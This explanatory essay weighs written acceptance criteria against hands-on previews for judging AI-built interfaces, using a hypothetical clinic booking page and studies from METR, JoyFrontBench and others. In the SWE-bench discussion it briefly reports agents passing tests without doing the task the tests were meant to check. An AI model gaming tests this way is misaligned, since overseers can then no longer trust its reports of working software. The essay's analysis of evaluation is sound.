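# Judging AI-Generated Interfaces by Preview and by Acceptance Criteria

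## How AI-built interfaces are made and checked

A user interface is the part of software that people see and operate, including its screens, buttons, forms and messages. Until recently, a designer drew it and a programmer turned the drawing into code, usually over days or weeks. An AI system can now produce a working interface from a short written request in minutes, so people's main job is to decide whether the result is right. They can write down beforehand what must be true of the finished software and then test for it, or they can open the result, try it, and say what to change.

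A hypothetical small dental clinic wants patients to book appointments online. It has two dentists, a receptionist and no programmer, so the receptionist asks an AI system for a booking page.

### From a request to a page

The booking page reaches a patient's phone as a few text files. HTML lists what is on the page, such as a heading, a calendar, a field for the patient's name and a button. CSS sets the colours, type sizes and spacing. JavaScript controls what happens when the patient taps something. Programmers call all of this the front end, and it is the only part the patient sees. The back end runs on a computer elsewhere, where it checks whether a slot is free, writes the appointment into a database and sends the confirmation e-mail.

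The receptionist's request goes to an agent, an AI system that writes, runs and changes software over many steps with little help. A large language model decides what to do, and tools let it edit files, run commands and open a browser. When asked for a booking page, the agent typically reads any code the clinic already has, plans the work, writes the files and starts the program. If there are error messages, it corrects the code and runs the program again.

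A one-line request leaves nearly everything open, including how long an appointment is, whether patients must create an account and what colour the button should be. The agent fills these gaps with its own assumptions. GitHub's announcement *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) points out that the request "add photo sharing to my app" may leave thousands of requirements unstated. Some of the agent's assumptions will be wrong, and people often find out which ones only when the work is well advanced.

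### Tests, previews and releases

A test is a small program that runs part of the software and compares the result with the expected one. For the clinic, a test might book nine o'clock on Monday, ask for the list of free slots, and fail if nine o'clock is still on it. Software engineers call whatever determines the correct result the test oracle, and it can be a rule, a reference output or a person looking at the screen. Once written, an automated test takes almost no effort to repeat after every edit, but it covers only what its author thought of.

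A preview is a running version of the software that people can use before release, often at a private web address with made-up data. In a preview of a clinic's booking app, a receptionist can make a booking on her own phone and see roughly what a patient would see, but she learns only about the paths she happens to take.

After the first version, programmers and agents update the software through changes, each a set of edits that one of them submits and the team releases as a unit. Programmers also call a change a "diff", which is the list of added and removed lines, or a "pull request", which is the request to merge those lines into the main code. In a code review, someone reads the change before the team merges it, looking for mistakes, security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. After the release, real patients use the new version. If it has a fault, the team can revert the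 change by restoring the earlier code, but this doesn't bring back appointments that patients lost in the meantime or recall e-mails already sent.

Coding agents have put code review under strain. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents made coding more productive, but the gains did not fully carry over to finished software because reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision. In *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, Kerner (2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software and 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review code that those same agents wrote. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, so the exact percentages warrant some caution,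 but the bottleneck also appears in Chen and Stratton's records of actual work.

### Vibe coding

In vibe coding, a person describes the software in ordinary language, runs what the AI produces, and prompts again until the result seems right. This cycle is a preview loop. The receptionist might ask for a bigger calendar, look at it, and then ask for the button to move up. The term "vibe coding" covers both a receptionist who has never seen a line of code and a professional who runs a full set of tests after each prompt. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 266 academic and practitioner sources and settled on a minimum definition in which a person gives instructions in natural language and a model writes and revises the code in response. A stricter definition adds that the person reads little or none of the code and judges it mainly by how the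 program behaves. But of 157 sources on how people work, 69 report automated tests or similar checks as part of the practice.

The name "vibe coding" comes from a post on X by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy on 2 February 2025. In a passage quoted in *Vibe coding* (Sarkar and Drosos, 2025), he describes accepting every edit without reading the diffs and pasting error messages back to the model without comment. The full post, reprinted in *Vibe Coding* (2026) on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, includes a sample request for an interface change: "decrease the padding on the sidebar by half". Karpathy recommended the method for weekend projects that nobody would keep. A year later, in a follow-up reproduced in gu-log's *Vibe Coding Turns One* (2026), he recalled that the models of early 2025 were weak enough to limit the method mostly to fun projects and demos.

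As models improved, the term spread, and many people now use it for any programming with an agent. The entry on Fowler's site proposes a separate term, "agentic programming", for work in which agents write all the code but programmers still review it and care about its structure. It separates the two practices because they have different consequences. The difference matters in practice for the clinic because nobody there is able to review the code.

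### Spec-driven development

In spec-driven development, a written specification comes first and the agent builds from it. *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (Böckeler, 2025) defines a "spec" as a structured document, or set of documents, that describes in natural language how the software should behave and guides the agent. A spec normally contains acceptance criteria, which are statements, written before the software exists, of what must be true for the work to be accepted, for instance that a patient who cancels receives an e-mail. A tool can help write these documents. *Introducing Kiro* (Swaminathan and Singh) describes how Kiro, a programming tool from Amazon Web Services, takes the single line "Add a review system for products" and generates requirements with acceptance criteria, then a technical design, then a list of tasks that includes tests, mobile layout and accessibility.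 The person is supposed to check each document before the agent goes on to the next.

People review agents' work less thoroughly than spec-driven development tools prescribe. For *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built such tools. Agents drafted the specifications, while people supplied the intent and corrected the drafts. But most of those who had not built a tool read the specifications only in part or had another agent read them. Nearly everyone checked the finished code with tests that agents had written. Agents can therefore write the criterion, the code and the tests without a person looking closely at any of them.

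Specification-driven development is much older than AI agents. Agarwal and colleagues trace the idea through five decades of software engineering, during which specifications repeatedly took a lot of work to write and went out of date as the software changed. The name existed by 2004, when *Agile Specification-Driven Development* (Ostroff, Makalsky and Paige, 2004) used it for a method that combined tests with "contracts", explicit statements of what a piece of code requires and what it guarantees. In 2025, agents became the readers of specifications. They can work from plain prose and can draft it in minutes.

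Vendors then offered the method as a remedy for vibe coding. Amazon Web Services launched a preview of Kiro on 14 July 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS launches Kiro* (2025). Swaminathan and Singh complained that a person can prompt their way to a working application and still have no record of what the model assumed and no way to tell whether the application meets its requirements. GitHub followed in September with Spec Kit, a free set of tools that follows the same sequence. By July 2026, Agarwal and colleagues had found specification files in 73,030 public code repositories, almost all of them added since the start of 2025. One account that generates apps automatically owns 13,749 of those repositories, so the number of human adopters is smaller. Practitioners use the method mostly for large new features and tend to skip it for small fixes and prototypes.

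### What agents can do in late 2026

In late 2026, an agent can build the clinic's booking page, including its database and e-mails, from a paragraph of instructions. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in 2026, can be used to create a website and then check that all its features work. Testers at the newsletter Latent Space, who had early access and tried the model on every practical task they could think of, concluded that it belongs to a new class of fully capable AI engineers. According to Under30CEO's *Agentic Coding Boom*, which summarises GitHub's annual report, agents now open more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub, up from 17% in March 2026, and can run for days at a time.

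The research organisation METR measures agents by the length of task they can complete, based on the time a human expert would need. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a warning that its test tasks could no longer reliably measure lengths above 16 hours. Those tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can score. When METR scored agents' work as a whole instead, performance dropped substantially. That result predates the newest models, but the distinction also applies to interfaces, where some qualities are much easier to score with a program than others.

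Reviewers' remaining complaints about the newest models are often of this second sort. *Astra is worth the fuss. We’re still keeping Fable*, a hands-on newsletter review, praises Astra's designs but warns that an attractive first result may not be a finished product. It also found that Astra tended to add text and interface elements that the task did not need. If the clinic's page had an unnecessary panel, every test of the booking function could still pass, but a patient might find the page confusing.

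### Five requirements for the booking page

The clinic's owner, one of the two dentists, asks for five things:

1. Two patients cannot take the same slot.
2. Text has enough contrast to read.
3. A first-time patient can book without help.
4. The page feels calm and trustworthy.
5. Cancelling deletes the record and e-mails the patient.

The agent delivers a page that seems to do all of this. How would anyone at the clinic know?

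The double booking the receptionist worries about happens when two patients load the page while a slot is free and press the button at almost the same instant. She cannot easily test this in the preview with one phone. If she books nine o'clock, the slot disappears from the calendar, but that only shows that a single booking works. A program could make simultaneous attempts, though somebody would still have to decide how many make a convincing trial and whether a slot counts as "taken" while a patient is still typing in her phone number.

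Contrast looks simpler to check because a computer can read the two colours it depends on from the page, but someone still has to decide how much contrast is enough. Pale grey text that the receptionist reads comfortably at her desk may be unreadable to an eighty-year-old man holding a phone in sunlight. This leaves open whether a number can define enough contrast, and whose eyesight it should be based on.

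Nobody at the clinic can try the form as a first-time patient would. The receptionist knows that a "hygiene visit" is a cleaning, and the agent can complete the form because it wrote it. The clinic could watch some newcomers try, but it would have to decide how many must succeed and whether a patient who calls to ask which dentist to choose counts as having needed help.

Suppose the two dentists look at the same preview of a page that their patients, rather than they, will have to trust. One finds the pale blue page calm and the other finds it cold, like a bank's, though they agree about every colour, typeface and margin. It is not obvious that either is mistaken, or that either could have written down beforehand what would have pleased them.

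When a patient cancels, the page shows a message that the appointment is gone. A few lines of front-end code can produce that message whether or not the back end erased anything. The record might remain in the database or in a backup, and the e-mail might land in a spam folder or go to a different patient. Someone would have to check for these failures outside the booking page, preferably before release, because if the button deletes the wrong patient's record, reverting the code won't restore it.

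## What acceptance criteria can fix in advance

The goal "Two patients cannot take the same slot" states what the clinic's owner wants to prevent, but it doesn't specify when a slot counts as taken or what the patient who loses it should see. An acceptance criterion specifies these details as a condition that the finished software will either meet or fail.

A specification usually contains many such criteria, along with background and design decisions. A test checks a criterion only in particular cases, so one criterion may need many tests, and software can pass a test but still fail the criterion. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of coding agents' attempts to speed up slow software, examined the tests that came with 28 merged fixes. For 17 of the fixes, the tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they could not have shown that the fix worked.

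Writing a good criterion takes care. *JoyFrontBench* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,596 criteria for 100 front-end problems drawn from interviews with more than 30 practitioners. Each criterion has a starting state, the actions to take, the expected result and the kind of evidence that counts. Reviewers checked that no criterion combined requirements that could fail separately. The clinic's fifth requirement would have failed that review because it combines deleting the record with e-mailing the patient, and a page can do either without the other. The same standard makes sense whether a person drafts the criteria or two agents negotiate them.

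### Two ways to write the double-booking rule

The Given/When/Then form, which the programmer Dan North popularised in the 2000s, describes one situation that a tester can act out:

> Given that the owner's nine o'clock slot on Monday is free and two patients have the page open,
> when both press "Book" for that slot at the same moment,
> then the database holds exactly one appointment for it, and the patient who did not get it sees a message that the slot is taken.

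EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, came out of Rolls-Royce in 2009, where Alistair Mavin and colleagues were writing requirements for aircraft engines. It gives each kind of requirement a fixed sentence pattern. "When" introduces an event, "while" a continuing state, and "if … then" something unwanted. A rule that always holds needs no opening keyword. The clinic would need two sentences:

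> The booking system shall hold at most one active appointment for each dentist and time slot. If a patient requests a slot that another patient has already booked, then the booking system shall refuse the request and show the slots that remain free.

The EARS sentences cover every slot, while the Given/When/Then version is a single example, so teams often use both. Writing either one also exposes a mistake in the original request. The clinic has two dentists, so two patients can come at nine o'clock, and an agent that followed the request literally would halve the clinic's capacity.

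Both versions also specify that a slot is taken once the appointment is in the database, so a patient who is still typing her phone number can lose the slot. The agent will decide when a slot is taken if nobody at the clinic does. If the clinic would rather hold the slot for her for five minutes, it needs another criterion, probably one that starts with "while".

A double booking can happen because checking a slot and filling it are separate steps. If two patients request nine o'clock at the same time, the software can find the slot free for both before it saves either appointment, and then save both. Suppose a script makes 300 pairs of simultaneous attempts and finds no double booking. If the fault occurred in 1% of attempts, the chance of missing it 300 times in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the clinic could be fairly confident that the fault is rarer than 1%. But the script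 would probably miss a fault that occurs once in 10,000 attempts. For a fault that rare, it is better to check how the programmer or agent set up the database. A constraint can make the database reject a second appointment for the same dentist and slot, so the order of the requests no longer matters.

### The test oracle and its three conditions

Agents can easily write hundreds of scripts that test a page by clicking through it, but a script is of little use without a reliable test oracle to tell a right result from a wrong one.

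*FrontendBench* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes a task that asks for a page that converts text to Base64, a way of writing data in ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols. For a short Chinese text, the correct output contains "5L2g5aW9", which anyone can work out before the page exists. The page that a model generated handled English but returned nothing for Chinese, so a test script failed it without anyone having to look at the page.

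An acceptance criterion fixed in advance needs a test oracle that exists before the software does and that testers can apply without the requester. This requires three things. First, someone must know the right answer when the criterion is written. Second, right and wrong versions must differ in something a tester can observe. Third, testers need a procedure for turning that observation into a verdict without asking the requester, so that two testers who follow it reach the same answer.

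The clinic's cancellation requirement meets these conditions, since a tester can query the database for the record and send the e-mail to a test mailbox. "Calm and trustworthy" lacks a test procedure, because nobody has a method for settling the two dentists' disagreement without involving them.

The clinic could rewrite the seemingly equally vague requirement that "a first-time patient can book without help" as "at least eight of ten people who have never seen the page complete a booking within three minutes, without asking anyone a question." This version meets all three conditions. Testing it still takes ten people, which shows that a criterion can be fixed in advance even when no program can check it.

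### Contrast as a worked example

The requirement for readable text becomes a criterion once someone chooses a number. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), set a minimum contrast ratio between text and its background. At level AA, which many laws refer to, the minimum is 4.5:1 for ordinary text and 3:1 for large text.

The calculation starts from the colour code. In #767676, each pair of characters gives the amount of red, green or blue on a scale from 0 to 255, written in base 16, so 76 means 7 × 16 + 6 = 118. Dividing by 255 gives a value c between 0 and 1. A screen's brightness does not rise in proportion to c, so a formula converts c into an amount of light:

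> c / 12.92 if c is at most 0.04045, and otherwise ((c + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4

Relative luminance, L, combines the results for red, green and blue (R, G and B), with most weight on green because the eye is most sensitive to it:

> L = 0.2126 R + 0.7152 G + 0.0722 B

The contrast ratio then compares the lighter colour, L1, with the darker one, L2:

> (L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05)

The 0.05 stands for stray light that reflects off the screen. White has a luminance of 1 and black of 0, so black on white gives 1.05 / 0.05, or 21:1, the highest possible ratio.

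In a grey, R, G and B are equal, and the three weights add up to 1, so L is the converted value. For #767676, c is 0.4627 and L is 0.1812. On white, the ratio is 1.05 / 0.2312, or about 4.54, so the text passes. For #777777, one step lighter, c is 0.4667, L is 0.1845 and the ratio is about 4.48, so the text fails. The W3C tells testers not to round, so 4.48 can't be counted as 4.5.

Hardly anyone could see the difference between those two greys, but with a fixed threshold every tester reaches the same verdict. A program can check all the text on the clinic's pages in seconds and repeat the check after each change. An agent can run the same calculation while it works and correct the colour before anyone sees the page. In its notes on the guideline, the W3C explains that 3:1 was an existing minimum for people with standard vision, and that 4.5:1 allows for the contrast sensitivity lost by someone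 with 20/40 vision, which is typical at about 80, the age of the clinic's patient.

A page can meet the contrast criterion and still be hard to read. The contrast formula doesn't account for where the reader is standing. If sunlight reflecting off a phone is half as bright as the screen's own white, a rough way to estimate the effect is to raise the formula's allowance for ambient light from 0.05 to 0.5. The ratio for #767676 text on white then drops from 4.54 to about 2.2. The formula also has no term for thin strokes, and it needs a single background colour, which text over a photograph doesn't have.

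### Which properties qualify

The interface properties that people most often write criteria for vary in how well they meet the three conditions. The table gives an example of each property for the booking page.

| Property | Possible criterion | What decides | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data rules | The database holds at most one active appointment per dentist and slot | A database constraint or query | Rules the clinic forgot, such as lunch breaks |
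| Behaviour | When a patient cancels, the slot shows as free within five seconds | A script that operates the page | Sequences of actions that nobody wrote down |
| Speed | On a named phone and a 4G connection, the calendar appears within 2.5 seconds in 95 of 100 loads | A timer | Slowness on other phones or with more data |
| Layout breakage | At widths from 320 to 1,920 pixels, no text leaves its box and no button covers another | A program that compares positions on the screen | A page that is intact but ugly |
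| Accessibility | Every form field has a label that screen-reader software can read aloud | A scanner for the label's presence, a person for its meaning | A label that is present but misleading |

Data rules and behaviour come closest to the ideal, and FrontendBench gives some idea of how well scripts can judge them. Zhu and colleagues built 148 tasks, mostly simple pages with basic interaction. Each prompt fixes the identifiers of important page elements, so a script can find the right button whatever the page looks like. The script operates the page in a browser, and the page scores 1 only if every check passes. Human experts scored the same pages, giving a 1 if all the functions worked and the page was visually sound. Across four models, scripts and experts agreed on 90.54% of pages on average. *UI-Bench* (Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega, 2025) quotes the figure as 90.45% and points out that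 it concerns specific behaviours, "not holistic taste".

That figure is probably higher than a script newly written by an agent would reach, because the scripts in the study had been debugged against expert verdicts. Whenever scripts and experts disagreed, the researchers looked for ambiguous prompts and badly aimed checks, corrected them, and repeated the process until agreement was high. Scripts and experts also each passed about three quarters of the pages, so they would have agreed on roughly 62% by chance. Correcting for this with kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, gives about 0.75. The remaining disagreements went both ways, with experts passing more of Gemini 2.5 Pro's pages than the scripts did (80% against 70%) but fewer of DeepSeek-R1's (68% against 75%).

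Automatic judgements agree less with people's as the questions become more subjective. *FronTalk* (2026), a benchmark in which models build pages over a conversation, found that automatic judgements matched people's less well on user experience than on whether a page met its instructions.

A timer can measure speed objectively, but deciding what to time is difficult. Timing a clinic's calendar with six made-up appointments, for example, may reveal nothing about its speed with 6,000 real ones. In *Merged, Not Measured*, about a third of the performance tests and benchmarks used a toy workload, with far less data than real users would have. Of 30 merged fixes that the researchers measured themselves, 18 delivered the improvement on the main workload, while nine showed no significant gain or made things slower.

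### How much of accessibility a program can check

Accessibility is the hardest property in the table to place because software can check some of it, as it can contrast, but a person has to judge the rest. A scanner can detect that a photograph has a text description for blind users, but it generally can't determine whether "image1" is a useful description of the clinic's entrance.

Estimates of the share of accessibility issues that scanners can find depend heavily on what people count. For *The Automated Accessibility Coverage Report*, Deque, which sells accessibility tools, compiled first-time audits of more than 13,000 pages and page states. The audits recorded nearly 300,000 issues, and Deque reports that automated tests found 57.38% of them. The more traditional method counts how many WCAG criteria a program can test, and gives a much lower figure. Roselli's *What Does X% of Issues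 Mean?* (2022) puts the generally accepted share at roughly 30%.

The two figures can both be right. If a page has nine pieces of pale text and one misleading label, a scanner that catches only the pale text finds 90% of the issues but covers half of the criteria involved. Deque argues that volume is the more meaningful measure, since some problems occur far more often than others. But a scanner can also score well on volume by finding many trivial faults. Roselli discusses an argument that this happened in Deque's case, because its share also falls to roughly 30% without the issues under criterion 4.1.1, a rule about tidy code that the W3C has since dropped. He allows that the match may be a coincidence.

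Deque's audits used WCAG 2.0 and 2.1, so they predate the current 2.2. A newer study from another vendor, AudioEye's *Study*, says its platform can test 32 of the criteria at levels A and AA, about double what most tools can reliably test. WCAG 2.2 has 55 such criteria, so most tools would cover around 29%, close to the older estimate. None of these figures comes from an independent source with recent data, but even the most generous leaves about two fifths of the problems to people. WebAIM, an accessibility organisation that scans a million home pages with its own tool, warns that a page with no detected errors is not necessarily accessible.

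The clinic can therefore require a clean scan as one criterion, but it would be a mistake to write "the page is accessible" as a criterion and judge it by the scan alone.

### Whether passing is enough

The agent's page could pass most of the clinic's criteria and still fail at something essential. In JoyFrontBench, Qiao and colleagues gave five coding models 70 problems and ran each model three times on each. The applications scored 87.69% on average across their tasks. The researchers also marked in advance which criteria were mandatory for the main thing a user would want to do. An application succeeded only if every core task met all its mandatory criteria and at least 80% of its criteria overall. By that standard, 51.52% succeeded.

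One financial dashboard failed despite scoring 90.48%. When a user entered a negative transfer amount, the program silently made it positive and continued to the confirmation, and a valid transfer did not update the budget. Similarly, a booking page that meets four of the clinic's five requirements is still unacceptable if it breaks the double-booking rule. For nearly half of the combinations of model and problem, some attempts succeeded and others failed, so a pass for one version of a page is weak evidence that a newly generated version will also pass.

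The exact success rate may be off because an AI model judged the individual criteria. In a separate check, its verdicts matched human verdicts on 83% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.65. One wrong verdict on a mandatory criterion changes the result for the whole application, and the researchers have not yet compared these application-level results with human verdicts.

A page can meet every criterion on a list and still be unacceptable if the list is incomplete. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested this on code in general, rather than on interfaces, by comparing automated test results with what a project would merge. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed all the tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its changes by hand and found none that a project could merge as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but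 all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one did not implement the core function correctly. The reviewers estimated that each of the four would take a person 26 minutes to fix on average, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for the whole task.

That sample was small, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects. METR (2026) addressed both weaknesses by having four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, review 296 AI-written changes from five models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming problems with automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treated that rate as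 the realistic ceiling, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were about 24 percentage points below the test scores, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

The benchmark has since lost some of its standing. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites flawed tests and the leakage of the benchmark's problems into models' training data. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that developers often write a test to validate one particular change, so a different but equally good solution may fail it. This looked rare in METR's study, where maintainers reviewed failed attempts at 27 problems and found only one problem where a valid solution had failed the tests. Agents also sometimes pass a test without doing the task it was meant to check.

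A defender of written criteria can reply that METR has shown only that those projects' tests were poor criteria. Much of what the reviewers complained about meets the three conditions. A maintainer already knows the project's formatting rules and documentation standards, can see whether a change follows them, and can often have a program check. METR accepts much of this. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could probably resolve many of the remaining problems.

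Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, has tried to write better criteria. For its *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source maintainers defined what "mergeable" meant in their own projects. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with a written rubric that covers correct behaviour, damage to existing features, style and the project's conventions. These criteria do catch more bad work by Cognition's own measure, with 81% fewer false positives (bad work that the grading accepts) than SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI recommended as a replacement.

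They took 40 hours of effort per task, though. That is reasonable for a benchmark that will grade many models, but a clinic that wants one booking page could hardly justify it. Better grading criteria also don't guarantee better work. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score on the harder successor, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), at 45.5%, and Cognition says models struggle to respect unstated constraints. Stating them should help, but JoyFrontBench suggests it won't be enough. About half of the applications in that benchmark failed, even though its reviewers had checked that every graded requirement followed unambiguously from the specification the agents received.

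The models METR tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would surely do better on the same tasks. It is less clear whether an employer would now accept their work as it stands. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks taken from the work of Epoch AI, a research group that does not mainly design interfaces. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two in the title, which were the strongest models available.

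The defender has a harder time explaining why the maintainers turned down about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had once merged. Some of these rejections may be due to the setting, since the problems were old and the projects' usual automated checks were unavailable. But the maintainers rated those same human changes as about 90% of the way to being mergeable on average, and METR attributes part of the disagreement to subjective judgement over the final details. A longer list of criteria would have settled those cases only if the maintainers could have said beforehand what they would object to.

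## Requirements recognised only on sight or in use

The maintainers in METR's study could say what was wrong with a piece of code once they saw it. People who commission screens have been in the same position for decades. When developers ask future users of a new decision-support system what screen layout they need, the users generally answer, "I can't tell you, but I'll know it when I see it." Boehm (2000), in *Spiral Development*, shortened this to IKIWISI and concluded that people generally can't know the requirements of a new interactive system before someone starts building it. A requirement is known on sight if its owner can recognise whether a version meets it but could not have stated it beforehand.

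IKIWISI upset an older ideal that Boehm (2000) recalls in *Requirements that handle IKIWISI, COTS, and rapid change*. Under that ideal, requirements came before design, cost estimates and programming, and had to be complete, consistent, testable and traceable (people could follow each part of the software back to the requirement behind it). Users who can't describe a screen can't supply a complete list, and pressing them for testable statements makes them decide too early. One specification for an editor required a button in the window for every operation. A tester could have checked this easily, but the buttons left too little room for viewing and editing, and the developer couldn't move any of the operations into menus because the specification had fixed the layout.

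Boehm's answer was to compare risks. Fixing a screen layout in advance may lock an awkward design into a contract, while leaving it open carries little risk if the layout is easy to change later. When two contractors' programs have to work together, vagueness is the greater risk, so he wanted precision. He also thought it risky to leave requirements unwritten when people know them in advance, expect them to stay much the same and understand their consequences. Agents have since made screens far easier to change, which strengthens the case for leaving the layout open, but the clinic's rule against double bookings is still as worth writing down as before.

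### Why a requirement is missing

A requirement can be missing from the clinic's list for at least four reasons.

Sometimes a requirement is missing because nobody thought of it. A mother tries to book a check-up for her six-year-old son, but the page has a single name field, which works only if the person booking is the patient. The receptionist could have explained that parents book for their children if anyone had asked her. In *No Silver Bullet*, an essay on why software remains hard to build, Brooks (1987) argued that clients usually don't know which questions they must answer and have almost never thought about the problem in the detail a specification needs.

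People know some other requirements well but can't put them into words. The dentist who finds the pale blue page cold could probably sort ten pages into calm and cold ones within a minute. If the agent asks what rule the dentist used, the dentist may say "softer", which could refer to the colours, the corners of the buttons or the wording.

A requirement can also emerge when parts that are each fine alone are combined. Suppose the clinic asks for an emergency number, a choice of dentist, a line about insurance and a privacy notice. Each is short and useful, but together they fill the first screen of a phone and push the calendar out of sight, so some patients conclude that they can't book online. Nobody had written that the calendar must be visible at once, because no single request would have hidden it.

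Finally, some requirements depend on how other people behave when they use the product. For example, patients who don't yet know their work schedule discover that cancelling takes one tap, so they book three slots and cancel two the evening before. The dentists then sit idle the next morning, even though every booking obeyed the rules.

These cases call for different remedies. A good checklist or interview can reveal that some parents book for a child. Examples help the dentist who can't explain "calm", and opening the whole page on a real phone reveals the hidden calendar. But the receptionist won't discover in a preview that patients hoard slots, because that only becomes visible with many patients over several weeks. She would have to learn it after release or from another clinic.

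### Found in use, testable afterwards

A property that people discover only by using the software may be testable from then on. Suppose the receptionist taps "Change appointment" in the preview and nothing happens. The acceptance criteria didn't mention this button, because the agent had added it without being asked. Once she has found the fault, the agent can write a test that presses the button and checks that the appointment opens, and can run it after every change.

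Three of the clinic's four missing requirements can become criteria in the same way:

- The form asks separately for the patient's name and the name of the person booking.
- On the clinic's test phone, the first row of free slots is visible without scrolling.
- A patient can hold at most one future check-up.

The calm page is the exception. With the hidden calendar, the clinic lacked only the right answer, and found it by trying the page. The clinic still has no procedure for testing whether a page feels cold, and more previews won't necessarily produce one. The dentist might learn from them that a white background is part of the problem, and the clinic could then require a cream one, but a cream page can still feel cold.

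People also sometimes write a testable criterion and only later find that it was the wrong one. Boehm describes an information system that a large government organisation ordered from the contractor TRW in the early 1980s, for more than a thousand users. The two parties wrote a response time of less than one second into the contract, based largely on surveys of those users and a crude performance analysis. After two thousand pages of requirements, the software architects found that only a highly customised design with more than 25 minicomputers could achieve that response time, at a cost of nearly $100 million.

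The customer and TRW then built a prototype and learned that a four-second response would satisfy users 90% of the time. A design that met this figure cost $30 million. A timer can check a one-second limit as easily as a four-second one, but the parties needed the prototype to find out what limit to specify.

### Criteria drift

In all these cases the requirement stays the same once someone has found it. But judging actual outputs can also change a person's standards, an effect that Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*. The outputs in that study were short texts from a language model, so the finding applies to interfaces only by analogy.

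Nine practitioners who had built products with language models each spent up to 40 minutes with EvalGen, a tool for creating automatic checks of a model's output. They used it on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets, describe each in a sentence, and not list hashtags. Participants graded the answers as good or bad and settled on criteria, which EvalGen turned into checks. They could start by accepting criteria the tool suggested, writing their own, or grading some answers. Seven started with criteria and two with grading.

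Participants needed criteria to grade the answers, but they worked out those criteria by grading. One who had started with criteria said afterwards that the tool should force everyone to look at 20 or more examples first. Some went back to change earlier grades. Another participant twice marked an answer as bad without believing it was, just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

Shankar and colleagues saw two kinds of drift, both in the same five participants. Participants wanted to add criteria when they met a new type of bad answer, and they also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants at first rejected any answer that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. A third had a rule against hashtags but had not considered whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained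 "#Nike" until the model produced answers of both sorts.

The added criteria are simply requirements that nobody had thought of. The move from "all" to "most" is harder to interpret. The two participants may have realised that their rule was too strict, or they may have got used to a model that kept breaking it. Similarly, a clinic owner who insists that patients must be able to book in three taps might look at five versions that all need six and decide that six is fine.

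It is also unclear whether criteria eventually settle. Shankar and colleagues suspect that more time would not help, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs in front of them, and a new model would produce different outputs. That is plausible, but the sessions were short and only three participants returned to revise their criteria after seeing the full results, so the study can't show what would happen after a week of grading.

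Some newer tools are designed around criteria drift. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) introduces Attune, which helps people derive scoring criteria from outputs instead of requiring them upfront. Users compare outputs that received the same score with outputs that received different ones, and write rules that must account for every output in the set. This makes it harder to base a rule on one memorable example, though a rule that fits the whole set may still fail on a new output.

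### Discovery or overfitting

In machine learning, a model overfits when it matches its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, ask how much of criteria drift is people overfitting in the same way. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used services like theirs. For each of three requests to a chatbot, each participant wrote criteria for the answers, first from the request alone and then after reading three answers. Five language models did the same.

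Reading the answers affected the criteria people wrote. Beforehand, the dietitians had no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand. Afterwards, they added or refined an average of 4.2 such criteria each. Both groups of experts mentioned visual formatting only after reading the answers.

Some of the added criteria look like real discoveries. For example, one dietitian ruled out the paleo diet after an answer recommended it. Others look more like descriptions of what was on the screen. After one answer opened by calling a food product a poor choice, a dietitian added the criterion that an answer should say "right away" whether the product is an ideal choice. Experts, lay people and models all based criteria on features the answers already had, and their lists became more alike.

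The dietitian may have realised that clients need the verdict first. Or she may just have liked that answer, and might have praised the opposite order if she had seen it done well. Szymanski and colleagues leave the question open, and their design could not have settled it because nobody later applied the criteria to new answers.

Testing the criteria on new outputs would distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the dentist writes down what makes a page calm, looks at five versions and revises the list. She then judges ten new versions without consulting the list, while someone else scores the same ten with both the old list and the new one. If the new list predicts her verdicts better, she has learned something about what she wants. If it does better only on the five versions she had already seen, she has overfitted. Researchers could also show different sets of pages to randomly chosen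 groups. Real discoveries should turn up in several groups, whereas overfitted criteria should vary with the pages each group saw.

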